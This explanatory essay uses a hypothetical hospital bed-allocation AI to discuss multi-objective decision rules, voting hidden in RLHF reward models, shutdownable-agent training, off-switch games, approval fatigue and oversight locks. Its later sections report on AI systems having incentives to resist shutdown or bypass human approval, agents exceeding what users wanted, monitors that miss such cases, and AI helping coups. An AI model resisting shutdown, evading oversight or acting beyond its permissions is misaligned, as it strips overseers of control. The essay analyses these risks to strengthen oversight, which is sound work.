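Pooling the beds in the city scores 0.9 on lives, 0.4 on access and 0.8 on cost. Keeping them in the towns scores 0.8 on lives, 0.9 on access and 0.5 on cost. The choice between the two plans depends on the method used to compare them.

| Method | Plan it selects | What someone decides in advance | Where a score can return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limit: access must reach 0.5 | Towns | The limit | Choosing among the plans that pass |
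| Strict priority: lives first | Pooling | The order | Deciding how small a difference counts as a tie |
| Protect the worst-served objective | Towns | The scales | Converting objectives to those scales |
| Majority vote, one sub-model per objective | Pooling | Who votes, and by what rule | Weighted votes and tie-breaks |
| Short list of undominated plans | Both, for people to choose | Which objectives count, and who chooses | Sorting or trimming the list |

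Hard limits suit things the hospital should never do, such as selling a bed. Budgets are limits too, but they tend to lead back to a single score. If the system may transfer only 20 patients a month, it has to judge whether today's patient needs a transfer more than someone who may arrive next week, and the easiest way to do that is to score every patient on one scale.

Under strict priority, the system would choose pooling even if its advantage on lives were only 0.001. Designers usually soften the rule by treating small differences as ties, or by ignoring any gain above a threshold. If differences of up to 0.02 on lives count as ties, the system will give up as much as 0.02 on lives for any gain in access, however small.

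Protecting the worst-served objective can stop a system with many objectives from acting. If each action had an independent 10% chance of harming each of 30 objectives, only about 4% of actions would harm none, so the system would usually do nothing. In *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas propose a compromise that penalises losses heavily without forbidding them. In one version, a gain of *x* counts as ln(*x* + 1), a loss of *x* counts as 1 − eˣ, and the system adds up the results.

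In simple simulated tasks, this version learned faster than a method with thresholds. But the final sum is a single score, and it is very sensitive to units. A loss of 2 on one objective needs a gain of about 594 on another to offset it. Halving the scale of both objectives would reduce the required gain to about 9 in the original units.

Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert accept in *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important* that designers must set some relative scale between objectives. One reader commented that a system that combines its objectives with a formula is really pursuing one complicated objective. The reader still saw advantages in keeping the separate values, because people can inspect them and can change the formula while the system is running. Those advantages matter for shared control only if some of the people inspecting the values or changing the formula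 are not on the vendor's staff.

Objectives can also be combined into a single score during training, before anyone at the hospital sees the system. The technical report for *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026), a language model from the Korean company Naver, describes training agents on a weighted sum of three rewards, for completing the task, using the right format and answering in the right language. The developers tuned the weights for each domain and level of difficulty. This is ordinary engineering, but an auditor who examined only the finished agent would not see how the rewards had been weighted.

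Headline metrics have a similar effect after deployment. If the vendor's contract pays a bonus for "overall performance", the vendor has a reason to tune the system to the formula that defines it, even if the screens in the wards show three separate scores.

### The vote inside human feedback

Chatbots learn much of their behaviour from people's preferences, through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a *reward model* that gives each answer a score. Further training then makes the chatbot more likely to give answers with high scores. The usual reward model assumes that someone prefers answer *a* to answer *b* with probability

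e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b)),

where u is the score. This makes sense for one person whose choices are a little erratic. In practice developers pool comparisons from many people, who may want different things.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that fitting this model to pooled comparisons ranks the answers by *Borda count*. In a Borda count with three options, each voter gives 2 points to their first choice, 1 to their second and none to their third.

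Suppose six people rank three answers A, B, C and four rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Points from the six | Points from the four | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| B | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| C | 0 | 4 | 4 |

A majority of six to four prefers A to B, and the same majority prefers A to C. But the reward model fitted to these comparisons ranks B first, with scores of about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. It therefore predicts that people will prefer B to A 58% of the time, when only 40% do.

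B is a defensible choice, since nobody ranks it last, but nobody chose the rule. As with the winter plans, the winner can depend on which options are listed. Without C, A would have won by six to four. Voters can also change the result by misreporting their rankings. If three of the six who favour A put C above B, B falls to 11 points and A wins.

The count also doesn't measure how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from rich families and would rather not read about grants for poor students. The chatbot learns from pooled feedback to leave the grants out, which saves most users a little time but greatly harms a few. They prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. However, a rule that gave more weight to strong feelings could favour extremists.

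The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair and a reward model that can give any answer any score. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) shows that training can also override majorities when the form of the reward model is restricted. However, *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result showing that training follows the majority if a single person labels each comparison. The voting rule therefore depends partly on how a company organises its labelling, which few outsiders can see.

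Pooling can merge different objectives as well as different people's judgements. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public dataset in which raters chose the more helpful answer in half the comparisons and the less harmful answer in the other half. They then tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to extract harmful answers, and counted how often each model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. The rate was 52.4% for a model trained only on helpfulness, 3.7% for one trained only on harmlessness and 25.1% for one trained on both.

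Their remedy is a reward model that estimates a range of scores for each answer, which shows where the raters' standards conflict. Ranking answers by the bottom 1% of that range cut the jailbreak rate to 13.4% in the better of two versions, while accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. Without this ranking, the new models did slightly worse on jailbreaks than the ordinary one. The improvement therefore depends on a percentile that someone has to choose.

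### Training for groups that disagree

Later work tries to choose the voting rule deliberately. *Differential Voting* (2026) shows that different training formulas reproduce different voting rules, and treats the choice between them as a normative decision. Three of the alternatives would treat the ten people in the example as follows:

- *Nash learning* looks for the mix of answers that no other mix would beat in head-to-head comparisons. It selects A, so the majority gets its first choice and the other four get their last.
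- *MaxMin-RLHF* trains for whichever group the model serves worst. If the points measure how well each answer serves people, it selects B.
- Personalised models give A to the six and B to the four.

Personalisation is attractive for matters of style. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) points out that when preferences are aggregated, someone with minority tastes in formality, detail and tone gets a model that suits them in none of these. But personalisation cannot settle a shared decision, such as whether the hospital pools its beds or keeps them in the towns, because the same arrangement has to serve every patient.

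Nash learning has the best guarantee for the average user. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, compare the best achievable average benefit with what each method delivers in the worst case. The result depends on β, which measures how reliably people choose the answer that benefits them more. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee more than a fraction

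(2/β) × (1 − e^−β) / (1 + e^−β)

of the best average. This is about 39% when β is 5, and Nash learning achieves it. Standard training can do far worse when it must also keep the model close to its original version. If developers sample the comparison pairs badly, it has no such guarantee at all.

Making the rule explicit does not stop people from trying to exploit it. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes a method by Kleine Buening and colleagues that takes a median of several fitted models, which leaves raters little to gain by lying. The paper focuses on random dictatorship, where one randomly chosen person's preferences determine the outcome. Nobody gains by lying under that rule, but it gives one person all the power over any given decision.

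There is little evidence from working systems. For example, *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) tests a method that keeps groups' preferences apart on 971 comparisons by 60 simulated raters. The experimenters assigned the raters to groups that liked concise, detailed or technical answers. Real people are not already sorted into such groups, and whoever defines the groups decides which minorities the method can protect.

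### A parliament of models

Even if each objective has its own model and the models bargain, the system may still rely on a common score. "Automated Parliaments", a proposal by Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler, gives each of three moral theories (deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics) a delegate made of three models. One model writes an answer, another amends the other delegates' answers to suit its own theory, and the third scores the results. After every delegate has amended every other delegate's answer, the system weights each theory's scores by how much credence the designers give that theory, adds them up, and picks the answer with the highest total.

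Ouwerx and colleagues report that their design had a 57.3% lower loss than a baseline, but they tested only the scoring. They showed Claude, Bard and ChatGPT 40 moral questions with answers that people had scored under each of three theories, then had the models score answers to 20 more. The baseline models saw no examples and gave each answer a single score for all three theories. Loss was the sum of squared differences from the human scores.

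| Model | Loss with one score | Loss with three scores | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 4.60 | 2.98 | 35.2% |
| Bard | 12.23 | 3.39 | 72.3% |
| ChatGPT | 10.6 | 3.78 | 64.3% |

The 57.3% is the average of the three reductions. Because the parliament's models had both examples and separate scores, the experiment cannot show which of these helped. The published human scores suggest it was mostly the examples. Giving each answer the average of its three human scores would produce a loss of only 2.77, lower than any parliament's. The study is therefore weak evidence for separate scores, and it did not test bargaining.

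### Agents that leave some options unranked

Another approach is to train a system not to rank certain options. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) trained agents not to prefer runs of one length over another, so that the agents would have no preference about when people switch them off. The researchers count an agent as preferring an option if it always chooses that option, and as lacking a preference if it chooses at random.

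Their agents moved around a grid collecting coins, and could press a button to make the run longer. Each agent played the same grid many times without remembering its earlier attempts. On attempt *i*, its reward was

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

where *a* is how often it had already chosen a run of that length, *k* is the number of lengths available, *c* is the value of the coins it collected, *m* is the most it could have collected in that length, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. With λ at 0.9 and two lengths, repeating the first length on the second attempt multiplies the reward by 0.95, while switching multiplies it by 1.05. Since the agent cannot remember which length it chose before, it does best by choosing the length at random and then collecting as many coins as possible. Thornley and colleagues proved this and found that simple agents learned to do it.

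Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the method to language models in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. In their first version, a small Llama model faced 1,000 choices between a coin it could reach quickly and a more valuable one that required a longer run. With ordinary training, it always took the more valuable coin. When trained with the new reward, it took that coin 436 times and the other 564 times, and it never chose an option that wasted the time available.

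The latest results for *Towards Shutdownable Agents* cover two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and a harder test. In one case, a model drafting a speech can leave its chances of an early or late shutdown at 60% and 40%, or change them to 30% and 70%. The speech would score 4 after an early shutdown and 9 after a late one, but changing the chances lowers either score by one point. The change still raises the expected score from 6.0 to 6.5. After training, Qwen's average probability of making such changes had fallen from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's from 0.42 to 0.23. Llama's probability moved further from 0.5, so the training did more than make its choices random.

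These experiments show that a single training reward can produce incomplete preferences if the reward depends on earlier choices. But the experiments are simple multiple-choice tests, and their designers decided in advance which options the agent should leave unranked. An agent that chooses at random between unranked options also gives nobody else a say, so the hospital's system would have to pass an unranked pair to the three voting bodies.

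### When rewording changes the verdict

Random-looking choices can have a much less useful cause. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, tested whether nine language models follow any consistent policy when they face moral dilemmas. They set four conditions that do not depend on which policy it is:

- **Stability:** rewording a case does not change the verdict.
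- **Monotonicity:** as the stakes rise, the verdict may change once but does not swing back and forth.
- **Decisiveness:** the model does not give opposite verdicts on identical cases. Always waiting for a person counts as decisive.
- **Pareto viability:** when everyone involved prefers one permitted option, the model chooses it.

The models acted as agents in three simulated deployments. In one, the agent had to decide whether to stop a chemical spill before the legal review was complete. In another, it had to decide whether to recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer, and in the third, whether to explain a financial company's data policy or just link to it. Libert and colleagues wrote each case in five wordings at five levels of stakes. For each case, they ran each of the 25 combinations 100 times and added 1,000 trials in which extra information settled the dilemma, for a total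 of 10,500 trials per model.

No model met all four conditions in all three deployments. In the worst case, rewording alone changed how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a particular verdict by 99 percentage points. Eight of the nine models had a shift of more than 50 points in at least one case. Models that did well in one deployment did not reliably do well in the others. For example, on a combined scale from 0 to 1, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 on the spill and 0.21 on the data policy.

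Like other headline metrics, the combined scale can hide what went wrong. GPT-5.4 scored only 0.41 on the data policy, although it chose correctly whenever the extra information settled the matter. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.81 on the same policy, but it often insisted on giving the customer details from internal documents, even after the legal team warned that those documents contained errors and the customer asked to read the policy online.

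Newer models have surpassed all nine, and three scripted dilemmas are a small sample. Libert and colleagues also leave open whether the models have a settled policy that the wording obscures, or no settled policy. Training might bring out an existing policy, but without one the hospital would have to rely on restrictions around the model. In either case, the hospital should test the system it uses, in several wordings, before inferring any values from the verdicts.

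### Two checks on the hospital's system

Suppose the vendor says the bed system keeps lives and access as separate objectives. The auditor can check by looking for an exchange rate between the two in the system's choices. In each of these hypothetical cases, pooling beds would save more lives a year but lengthen the average journey.

| Extra lives saved | Minutes added | Minutes per life | System's choice |
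|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 3 | Pool |
| 2 | 14 | 7 | Pool |
| 3 | 33 | 11 | Pool |
| 2 | 26 | 13 | Keep in towns |
| 1 | 18 | 18 | Keep in towns |
| 2 | 50 | 25 | Keep in towns |

The system behaves as if one life were worth between 11 and 13 extra minutes. Six cases are too few to be sure, because coin tosses would also produce a clean split, with pooling below some rate and towns above it, in 7 of 64 sets, or 11%. With *n* cases the chance is (*n* + 1)/2ⁿ, which is about 0.002% for 20 cases. If the pattern holds, the auditor should ask who set the rate and whether the authority, the doctors' board and the patients' council agreed to it.

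If no rate fits, the objectives may be separate, the system may be using information the auditor left out, or its verdicts may be unstable. A second check, based on the small-improvement argument, helps distinguish these explanations. Suppose the system reports that it cannot rank the two winter plans. With weights of 0.5 on lives and 0.25 each on access and cost, both plans score 0.75, so "cannot rank" might only mean a tie. The auditor therefore raises pooling's score on lives from 0.90 to 0.92, and then to 0.99.

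| Comparison | One hidden score | Two weightings kept apart | Unstable verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling or towns | Tie | Unranked | Vary |
| Pooling with lives at 0.92, or towns | Pooling | Unranked | Vary |
| Pooling with lives at 0.99, or towns | Pooling | Pooling | Vary |
| Pooling with lives at 0.92, or original pooling | Improved version | Improved version | Sometimes the original |

The two weightings are the ones the bodies earlier considered reasonable (0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3). Pooling scores higher under both only with the large improvement. The last comparison is the most useful for detecting instability, because a system with any sensible policy should never prefer the original plan to a better version of it.

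The auditor should repeat every comparison in several wordings and examine the results for each wording separately. If one wording always produced "pool" and another always produced "towns", the average would be 50%, the same as for an agent with no preference. Small effects also need many trials, with about 400 of each version needed to reliably detect a shift from 50% to 60%.

The hospital would choose the wrong remedy if it mistook unstable verdicts for incommensurable values. When two plans truly can't be ranked, the three bodies have a choice to make, and the system should refer it to them every time. But a verdict that changes with the wording of the prompt is not evidence of a conflict of values for them to settle, and the vendor could decide the winter plan by editing the prompt.

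## Keeping a deployed system dependent on outsiders

The hospital's bed system may keep its objectives separate and refer hard choices to the voting bodies, but it could stop doing so once it no longer needs those bodies. It depends on outsiders for information about what people want, permission to run, and labour to carry out its allocations. Each dependence gives somebody a way to refuse, and ordinary use weakens all three. Every correction by a doctor helps the system predict the next one, so it needs to consult doctors less often. People who approve requests all day start to approve them without reading them. The hospital replaces porters and nurses with machines when the machines become cheaper.

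Chin and colleagues describe control as a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. An outsider who supplies one of these steps can halt the loop by withholding it, but only while the system has no other supplier.

### Information: when it pays to ask

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard account of why a machine might leave its off switch alone. In the game, a robot's only goal is to do what is best for a particular person, but it is unsure what that is. It is considering an action whose value to the person is U. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

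A perfectly rational person allows the action only when U is positive. Waiting therefore brings all the benefit of good actions and none of the harm of bad ones. Compared with the better of acting and switching off, the robot gains

Δ = min{E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0)}.

The first term is the benefit the robot would lose by switching itself off, and the second is the harm it would risk by acting without asking. Neither can be negative, so asking a perfect judge never makes things worse.

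Suppose the bed system can make a transfer that is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 otherwise. Acting yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, while deferring to a perfect judge yields 0.6 × 10 = 6. Real judges make mistakes, and these matter more as the system becomes more certain.

| Chance that the transfer is good | Act unasked | Ask a perfect judge | Ask a judge who is wrong 5% of the time | Highest error rate at which asking still pays |
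|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 | 5.3 | 43% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 8.45 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 9.4 | 2% |
| 0.999 | 9.97 | 9.99 | 9.49 | 0.2% |

At 0.6, a judge only slightly better than a coin toss is worth asking. At 0.99, the system does better by not asking a judge who is right 95% of the time, because the judge would block far more good transfers than bad ones. If *p* is the chance that the transfer is good, *G* the gain, *L* the loss and *e* the judge's error rate, asking beats acting when

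e < (1 − p)L / ((1 − p)L + pG).

The right-hand side shrinks towards zero as *p* approaches 1. The doctors need not become any worse for the system to outgrow them.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a similar result for a robot whose belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U, and π′ is its slope, then

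Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(the person overrules the robot's best guess).

The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the person's decisions follow the action's value. The second is the value that would be lost if the interruptions came at random. The paper's example of a case where the second term should outweigh the first is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, since few parents would want the toddler to be able to switch it off. A designer could keep a system asking for approval by making it less confident than the evidence warrants, but this would make it less useful, especially if it had many actions to choose from.

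Asking also takes the doctor's time. With a perfect judge and *p* at 0.99, asking gains only 0.2, so it isn't worthwhile if the interruption sets the doctor back by more than that. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* that if messages carry a penalty and the robot has no uncertainty, deferring is never the best choice, even when the person is perfectly rational. They also ran 1,000 simulations in which a robot learned someone's tastes from 30 slightly unreliable comparisons. Robots that tracked their own uncertainty sometimes deferred, but those that kept only a single best estimate never did. Benavoli and colleagues expect a system that must learn several competing objectives to stay uncertain for longer and so defer more often. If they are right, keeping lives, access and cost separate would also help to keep the system asking.

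### Information that only one side has

In the original off-switch game, the person knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) removes that assumption. In its example, someone asks an AI assistant to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs operating system version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the assistant knows which version the deletion program works with. The four combinations are equally likely.

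| | Program for version 1.0 | Program for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person does best by saying yes only on version 2.0, which gives an average of 1. If the assistant runs the older program without asking and asks only about the newer one, the average rises to 1.75. The best plan therefore sometimes bypasses the person, even though the person reasons perfectly and shares the assistant's goal.

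Garber and colleagues found cases in which two obvious remedies, telling the person more or telling the assistant less, backfired because the best plan then had the assistant ask less often. But if the assistant can pass on everything it has observed, the person can safely have the final say. The bed system reads monitors in four hospitals, while the doctor on duty knows what a patient's family said an hour ago. If a request reads only "Approve transfer?", the doctor, like the person with the files, must decide without knowing what the system has observed.

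The incentive to ask can fail for other reasons too. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) points out that an AI might not value learning, or might not be certain that asking would reveal people's actual preferences. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites work by Ryan Carey showing that a system with a wrong initial belief about people's values or rationality may refuse correction, even within a framework meant to make it accept correction. For example, a system convinced that doctors object to transfers out of habit would treat their objections as evidence about habits.

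### Fully updated deference

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that their model is limited because the robot can learn about its objective only from the person's decision about the switch. A robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute developed this into a general objection, the problem of "fully updated deference". An AI that defers only because people know something it does not will stop deferring once it has learned all it can from them.

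Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the objection with a system meant to fulfil human wishes. Because of a design flaw, it considers only three theories of what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and its programmers rush to switch it off, which is good evidence against the blue paperclip theory. If the system could only guess between the other two theories, letting people take over might serve its goal better. But it could also resist, find out whether people prefer red paperclips or yellow staples, and then make those. By its own standard, this is better than being switched off. A system that can foresee this would have a reason to protect itself from the beginning.

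Stuart Russell, one of the inventors of the off-switch game, replied that the example simply assumes the error. He argued that a well-designed system would never give the truth a probability of zero, so it would not become certain of something false. If its final model of what people want were wrong by only 0.1%, people would still get at least 99.9% of the value they could have had, probably far more than they would achieve unaided. And if continuing to observe might do harm, the system would also have reason to ask permission to keep observing.

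Yudkowsky answered that a system stops learning when gathering more evidence is no longer worthwhile, which can happen well before it is certain. He also expects any learning rule people can currently write down to settle far from what they value. Astral Codex Ten says the central question is whether a system could end up with a wrong view of what humans want that nothing can correct.

Yudkowsky's argument about control is stronger than Russell's. People hardly need the switch unless the learning rule is wrong, and in that case it may fail. Russell's approach is still useful while systems have a lot to learn, which may be a long time. But even if Russell were right about everything, a system that could predict all five hospital bodies perfectly would have no need to consult any of them. The bodies would get the decisions they would have made, but they would have no way to insist on those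 decisions if the predictions went wrong. The patients' council therefore needs a right to be consulted that does not depend on whether the system is uncertain.

### Approvals that nobody reads

Permission can provide that right. A system whose licence has expired should stop even if it correctly predicts that the bodies would have renewed the licence. The weakness is that the people who give permission may stop paying attention.

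The best current evidence comes from programmers using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which by default asks the user to approve each action. Anthropic's study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked how users changed that setting as they gained experience. New users turned on automatic approval throughout about 20% of sessions, as The Decoder reported. Users with around 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users.

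This looks like a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed, which may be sensible for work that a programmer can undo. It is a poor model for a hospital, because an interruption cannot stop a transfer that has already happened. Anthropic reported separately in March 2026 that users who still saw permission requests approved 93% of them. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so that figure does not show how many the users read. Finding that out would require planting bad requests among the real ones.

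Anthropic's answer was a mode in which another AI model screens the agent's actions and blocks risky ones. In a small test, it missed 17% of real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The mode may well be safer than a tired person clicking "yes", but it moves the power to grant permission from the user to the vendor. Park calls this "stacked delegation", because the customer delegates judgement to a system whose limits somebody else controls.

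The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including those that decide which emergency patients to treat first. Providers must design these systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, override their outputs and stop them. Overseers must also be able to guard against what the Act calls "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

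These duties were due to apply from August 2026. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Even then, the Act will set no minimum for how many errors an overseer must catch. A hospital could probably satisfy many of the duties on paper with a well-trained doctor who approves everything.

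### Locks that outsiders hold

Technical locks can make permission harder to ignore. The simplest is an authorisation that expires, but it makes a system depend on people only if someone has to decide whether to renew it. Websites, for example, prove their identity with certificates, and those issued since March 2026 last at most 200 days. This limits how long a thief can use a stolen certificate, but most sites renew theirs automatically, without anyone reconsidering.

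Splitting a key ensures that no one person can renew alone. Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. To let any two of three holders recover a secret, the person splitting it chooses a straight line whose height at zero is the secret and gives each holder a different point on the line, other than the one at zero. For example, if the secret is 7 (real keys are much larger numbers), the slope is 3 and all arithmetic wraps round at 11, the points at 1, 2 and 3 have heights 10, 2 and 5. Any two points determine the line and therefore the secret. A single point is consistent with every possible secret, so its holder learns nothing. Requiring three holders takes a quadratic curve instead of a line, and each additional holder required raises the degree of the curve by one.

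The internet's address system has used split control since 2010. Its master key is stored in secure hardware at two sites in the United States, and at least three of a site's seven appointed volunteers must help unlock it there. They meet about four times a year to sign the keys for the following months. If they stopped meeting, the signatures would eventually expire, and many computers would reject the system's answers.

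The arrangement has come under strain twice. In February 2020 a jammed safe delayed a ceremony. That April, during the pandemic, the organisers produced nine months of signatures at once in case nobody could travel. This was a reasonable precaution, but a refusal by the volunteers would then have had no effect for most of a year. An organisation that collects approvals in advance weakens its approvers' power to refuse in the same way.

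Splitting the key to an AI model's weights among several holders gives weaker protection after the weights are unlocked. Once a computer has loaded them, the operator can keep that computer running or make an unlocked copy. For lasting protection, the holders would have to control something the system needs repeatedly.

A deployed system could be made to depend on outsiders for computing power. In 2024 Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the research organisation RAND described "offline licensing" for AI chips. Each chip would carry an identity number, a meter and a means of checking a regulator's digital signature. The owner would buy a licence for a set amount of computation, and the chip would stop or slow down when that ran out. The chip could check the signature itself, so it would not need an internet connection.

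Offline licensing remains a proposal. Some of its parts exist: manufacturers already sell processors with features that a paid licence unlocks, and Nvidia has built optional software that checks where its chips are. But the chips already in data centres have no meter to enforce such licences, and a determined owner with physical access might disable one. A single regulator that signed every licence could also shut down any AI project in the country, so the signing key would need several holders as well.

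Sawaf (2026), in *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance*, proposes a judgement layer that connects to a running AI system but sits outside the provider's organisation and computers. Outside authorities could see the system's behaviour and inspect the layer's decisions. Sawaf argues that a provider cannot govern itself any more than a football team can referee its own match, and notes that no AI company paused when an open letter asked them to in March 2023. The comparison goes too far, because a company's internal checks do stop some harmful releases. But Sawaf identifies a real weakness, since regulators learn mostly what providers choose to report.

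Sawaf's layer would add a dependence only if the system could not act without the layer's approval. If the layer only monitored the system, outsiders would learn what it was doing but would need another way to stop it. The layer's designers would also have to decide whether the system keeps running when the layer fails. If it does, attackers have a reason to break the layer, and if it doesn't, everyone who relies on the system needs a fallback.

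| Lock | Status | How it can become nominal |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation that expires | In wide use, including for staff access to model weights | Software renews it automatically |
| Key split among several holders | In use for the internet's address system | Holders sign far in advance, or someone keeps an unlocked copy |
| Licences checked by AI chips | Proposed; some components exist | Older chips have no meter, or owners disable it |
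| External judgement layer | Proposed | The system can act without waiting for it |

The people who hold a lock must also be willing to refuse. In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer notes that people must recognise that a system is dangerous and then act to switch it off, but may prefer to keep enjoying its benefits. Conitzer explores giving an AI the primary goal of getting itself switched off, with useful work as its second choice. The off button would sit behind a barrier that only a dangerously capable system could get through, so a system that became that capable would switch itself off. Conitzer admits that people might then restart the system behind a stronger barrier, or might already depend on it so heavily that its shutdown would be a disaster.

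Law could be another obstacle if some future AI systems acquired legal rights. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, argue that even a system with a right to continued existence could lawfully have a mandatory off switch, as long as suspension is reversible, its weights and state are stored, and someone reviews the case periodically. Permanent deletion would be harder to justify. Reversible suspension is also the better design in practice, because people will stop a system more readily if they can restart it.

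### Labour: the need for many hands

A ruler needs people to carry out orders and is powerless if enough of them stop obeying. In the sixteenth century, the French writer Étienne de La Boétie described tyranny as a chain in which half a dozen favourites control six hundred people, who control six thousand more.

Coups have failed several times because people they depended on refused to cooperate. When right-wing soldiers seized Berlin in March 1920, senior civil servants refused to work for them, the trade unions called a general strike, and the coup collapsed within days. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners ordered an elite KGB unit to prepare to storm the Russian parliament building. Its officers refused, and the coup failed on its third day. But refusal is not always enough. In May 1989 Xu Qinxian, who commanded one of China's best armies, declined to lead it against the protesters in Beijing.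 His superiors replaced him and sent the army in.

Loyal AI systems could remove this check, and Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that the systems could do so without replacing everyone. They note that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when other forces did not intervene, so a modest number of automated units might be enough. They recommend training AI systems to refuse to help with coups, testing them for secret loyalties, and giving several institutions oversight of the most capable ones.

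If a plan needs *n* helpers and each independently refuses with probability *r*, the chance that all comply is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. If *r* is 5%, ten helpers all comply about 60% of the time and a hundred about 0.6% of the time. Real helpers influence one another, and a ruler can replace a few who refuse, as China's leaders did. But a hundred copies of one AI model offer much less protection than a hundred people. If one copy complies with an order, the others probably will too, so the chance of full compliance stays near 95%.

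Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, tries to preserve the check by having the AI itself refuse. It notes that illegitimate seizures of power have needed many people's cooperation, and asks Claude to see itself as one of these "many hands" and refuse to help, even if the request comes from Anthropic. This could be valuable, because a widely used model that refuses would do so everywhere at once. But whoever can retrain the model can remove the refusal everywhere too, and a model that misjudges which government is legitimate will make the same mistake wherever it is used. The constitution partly guards against such mistakes by telling Claude to decline openly, without sabotage and without resisting being switched off. Refusal by AI can supplement refusal by people, but it needs some outside check on who may change the model.

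### Losing influence without a coup

The need for labour could also disappear without anyone planning it, and institutions that no longer needed people's work or taxes would have less reason to serve them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues add that each such change would make the next easier. For example, companies that profited from AI could lobby for laws that favoured it, and AI-written media could make those laws seem natural. People might become richer while their share of influence shrank, and later become unable to protect what they had.

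Oil states offer a partial test of whether governments become less democratic when they don't need their people's money. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries and found that those with more oil wealth tended to be less democratic. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over a much longer period and found no sign that oil made them more authoritarian. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. The evidence gives some support to the worry, but it also suggests that strong institutions can survive the change. Oil is a milder test than AI because even the richest oil state still needs soldiers and clerks, whom AI might replace.

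Kulveit and colleagues' argument does not require AI systems to be disloyal to the people they replace. One objection is that people might have more influence than they do now if everyone had a loyal and capable AI agent and a share in the profits. However, shareholders who each want the best return may all instruct their agents to favour companies that employ nobody. A right to income also depends on whoever enforces it, and the recipients would have little to withhold in response if payments stopped.

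Audrey Tang debated this problem with plex, a pseudonymous AI safety researcher. plex expects systems that wait for human input to lose to systems that don't, however good everyone's intentions. plex thought a law requiring every AI to keep people involved would produce only the minimum involvement needed to comply. Tang compared this to someone with a duty to keep a garden planting a plastic one.

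Tang's counterexample was the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on gases that damage the ozone layer. Governments committed to phasing out the gases when substitutes were not yet ready at scale, and companies developed them to meet the deadline. Tang thinks a similar commitment could make it irresponsible, and eventually unprofitable, to build AI systems without limits. plex replied that the substitutes turned out to be cheap, that nobody has yet held back a technology as valuable as AI, and that breaking the rules would cost much less than detecting the breach. By the end they agreed that local communities could not protect themselves without a wider system that could stop defectors.

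plex's argument is strong where rivals compete on speed and profit, as in trading or war. It is weaker for a public hospital, which does not go out of business if its bed allocation is a little slower than the next region's. Regulators can also require every hospital to bear the same cost. The plastic garden is a danger in either setting, and the hospital can test for it.

### Maintaining dependence at the hospital

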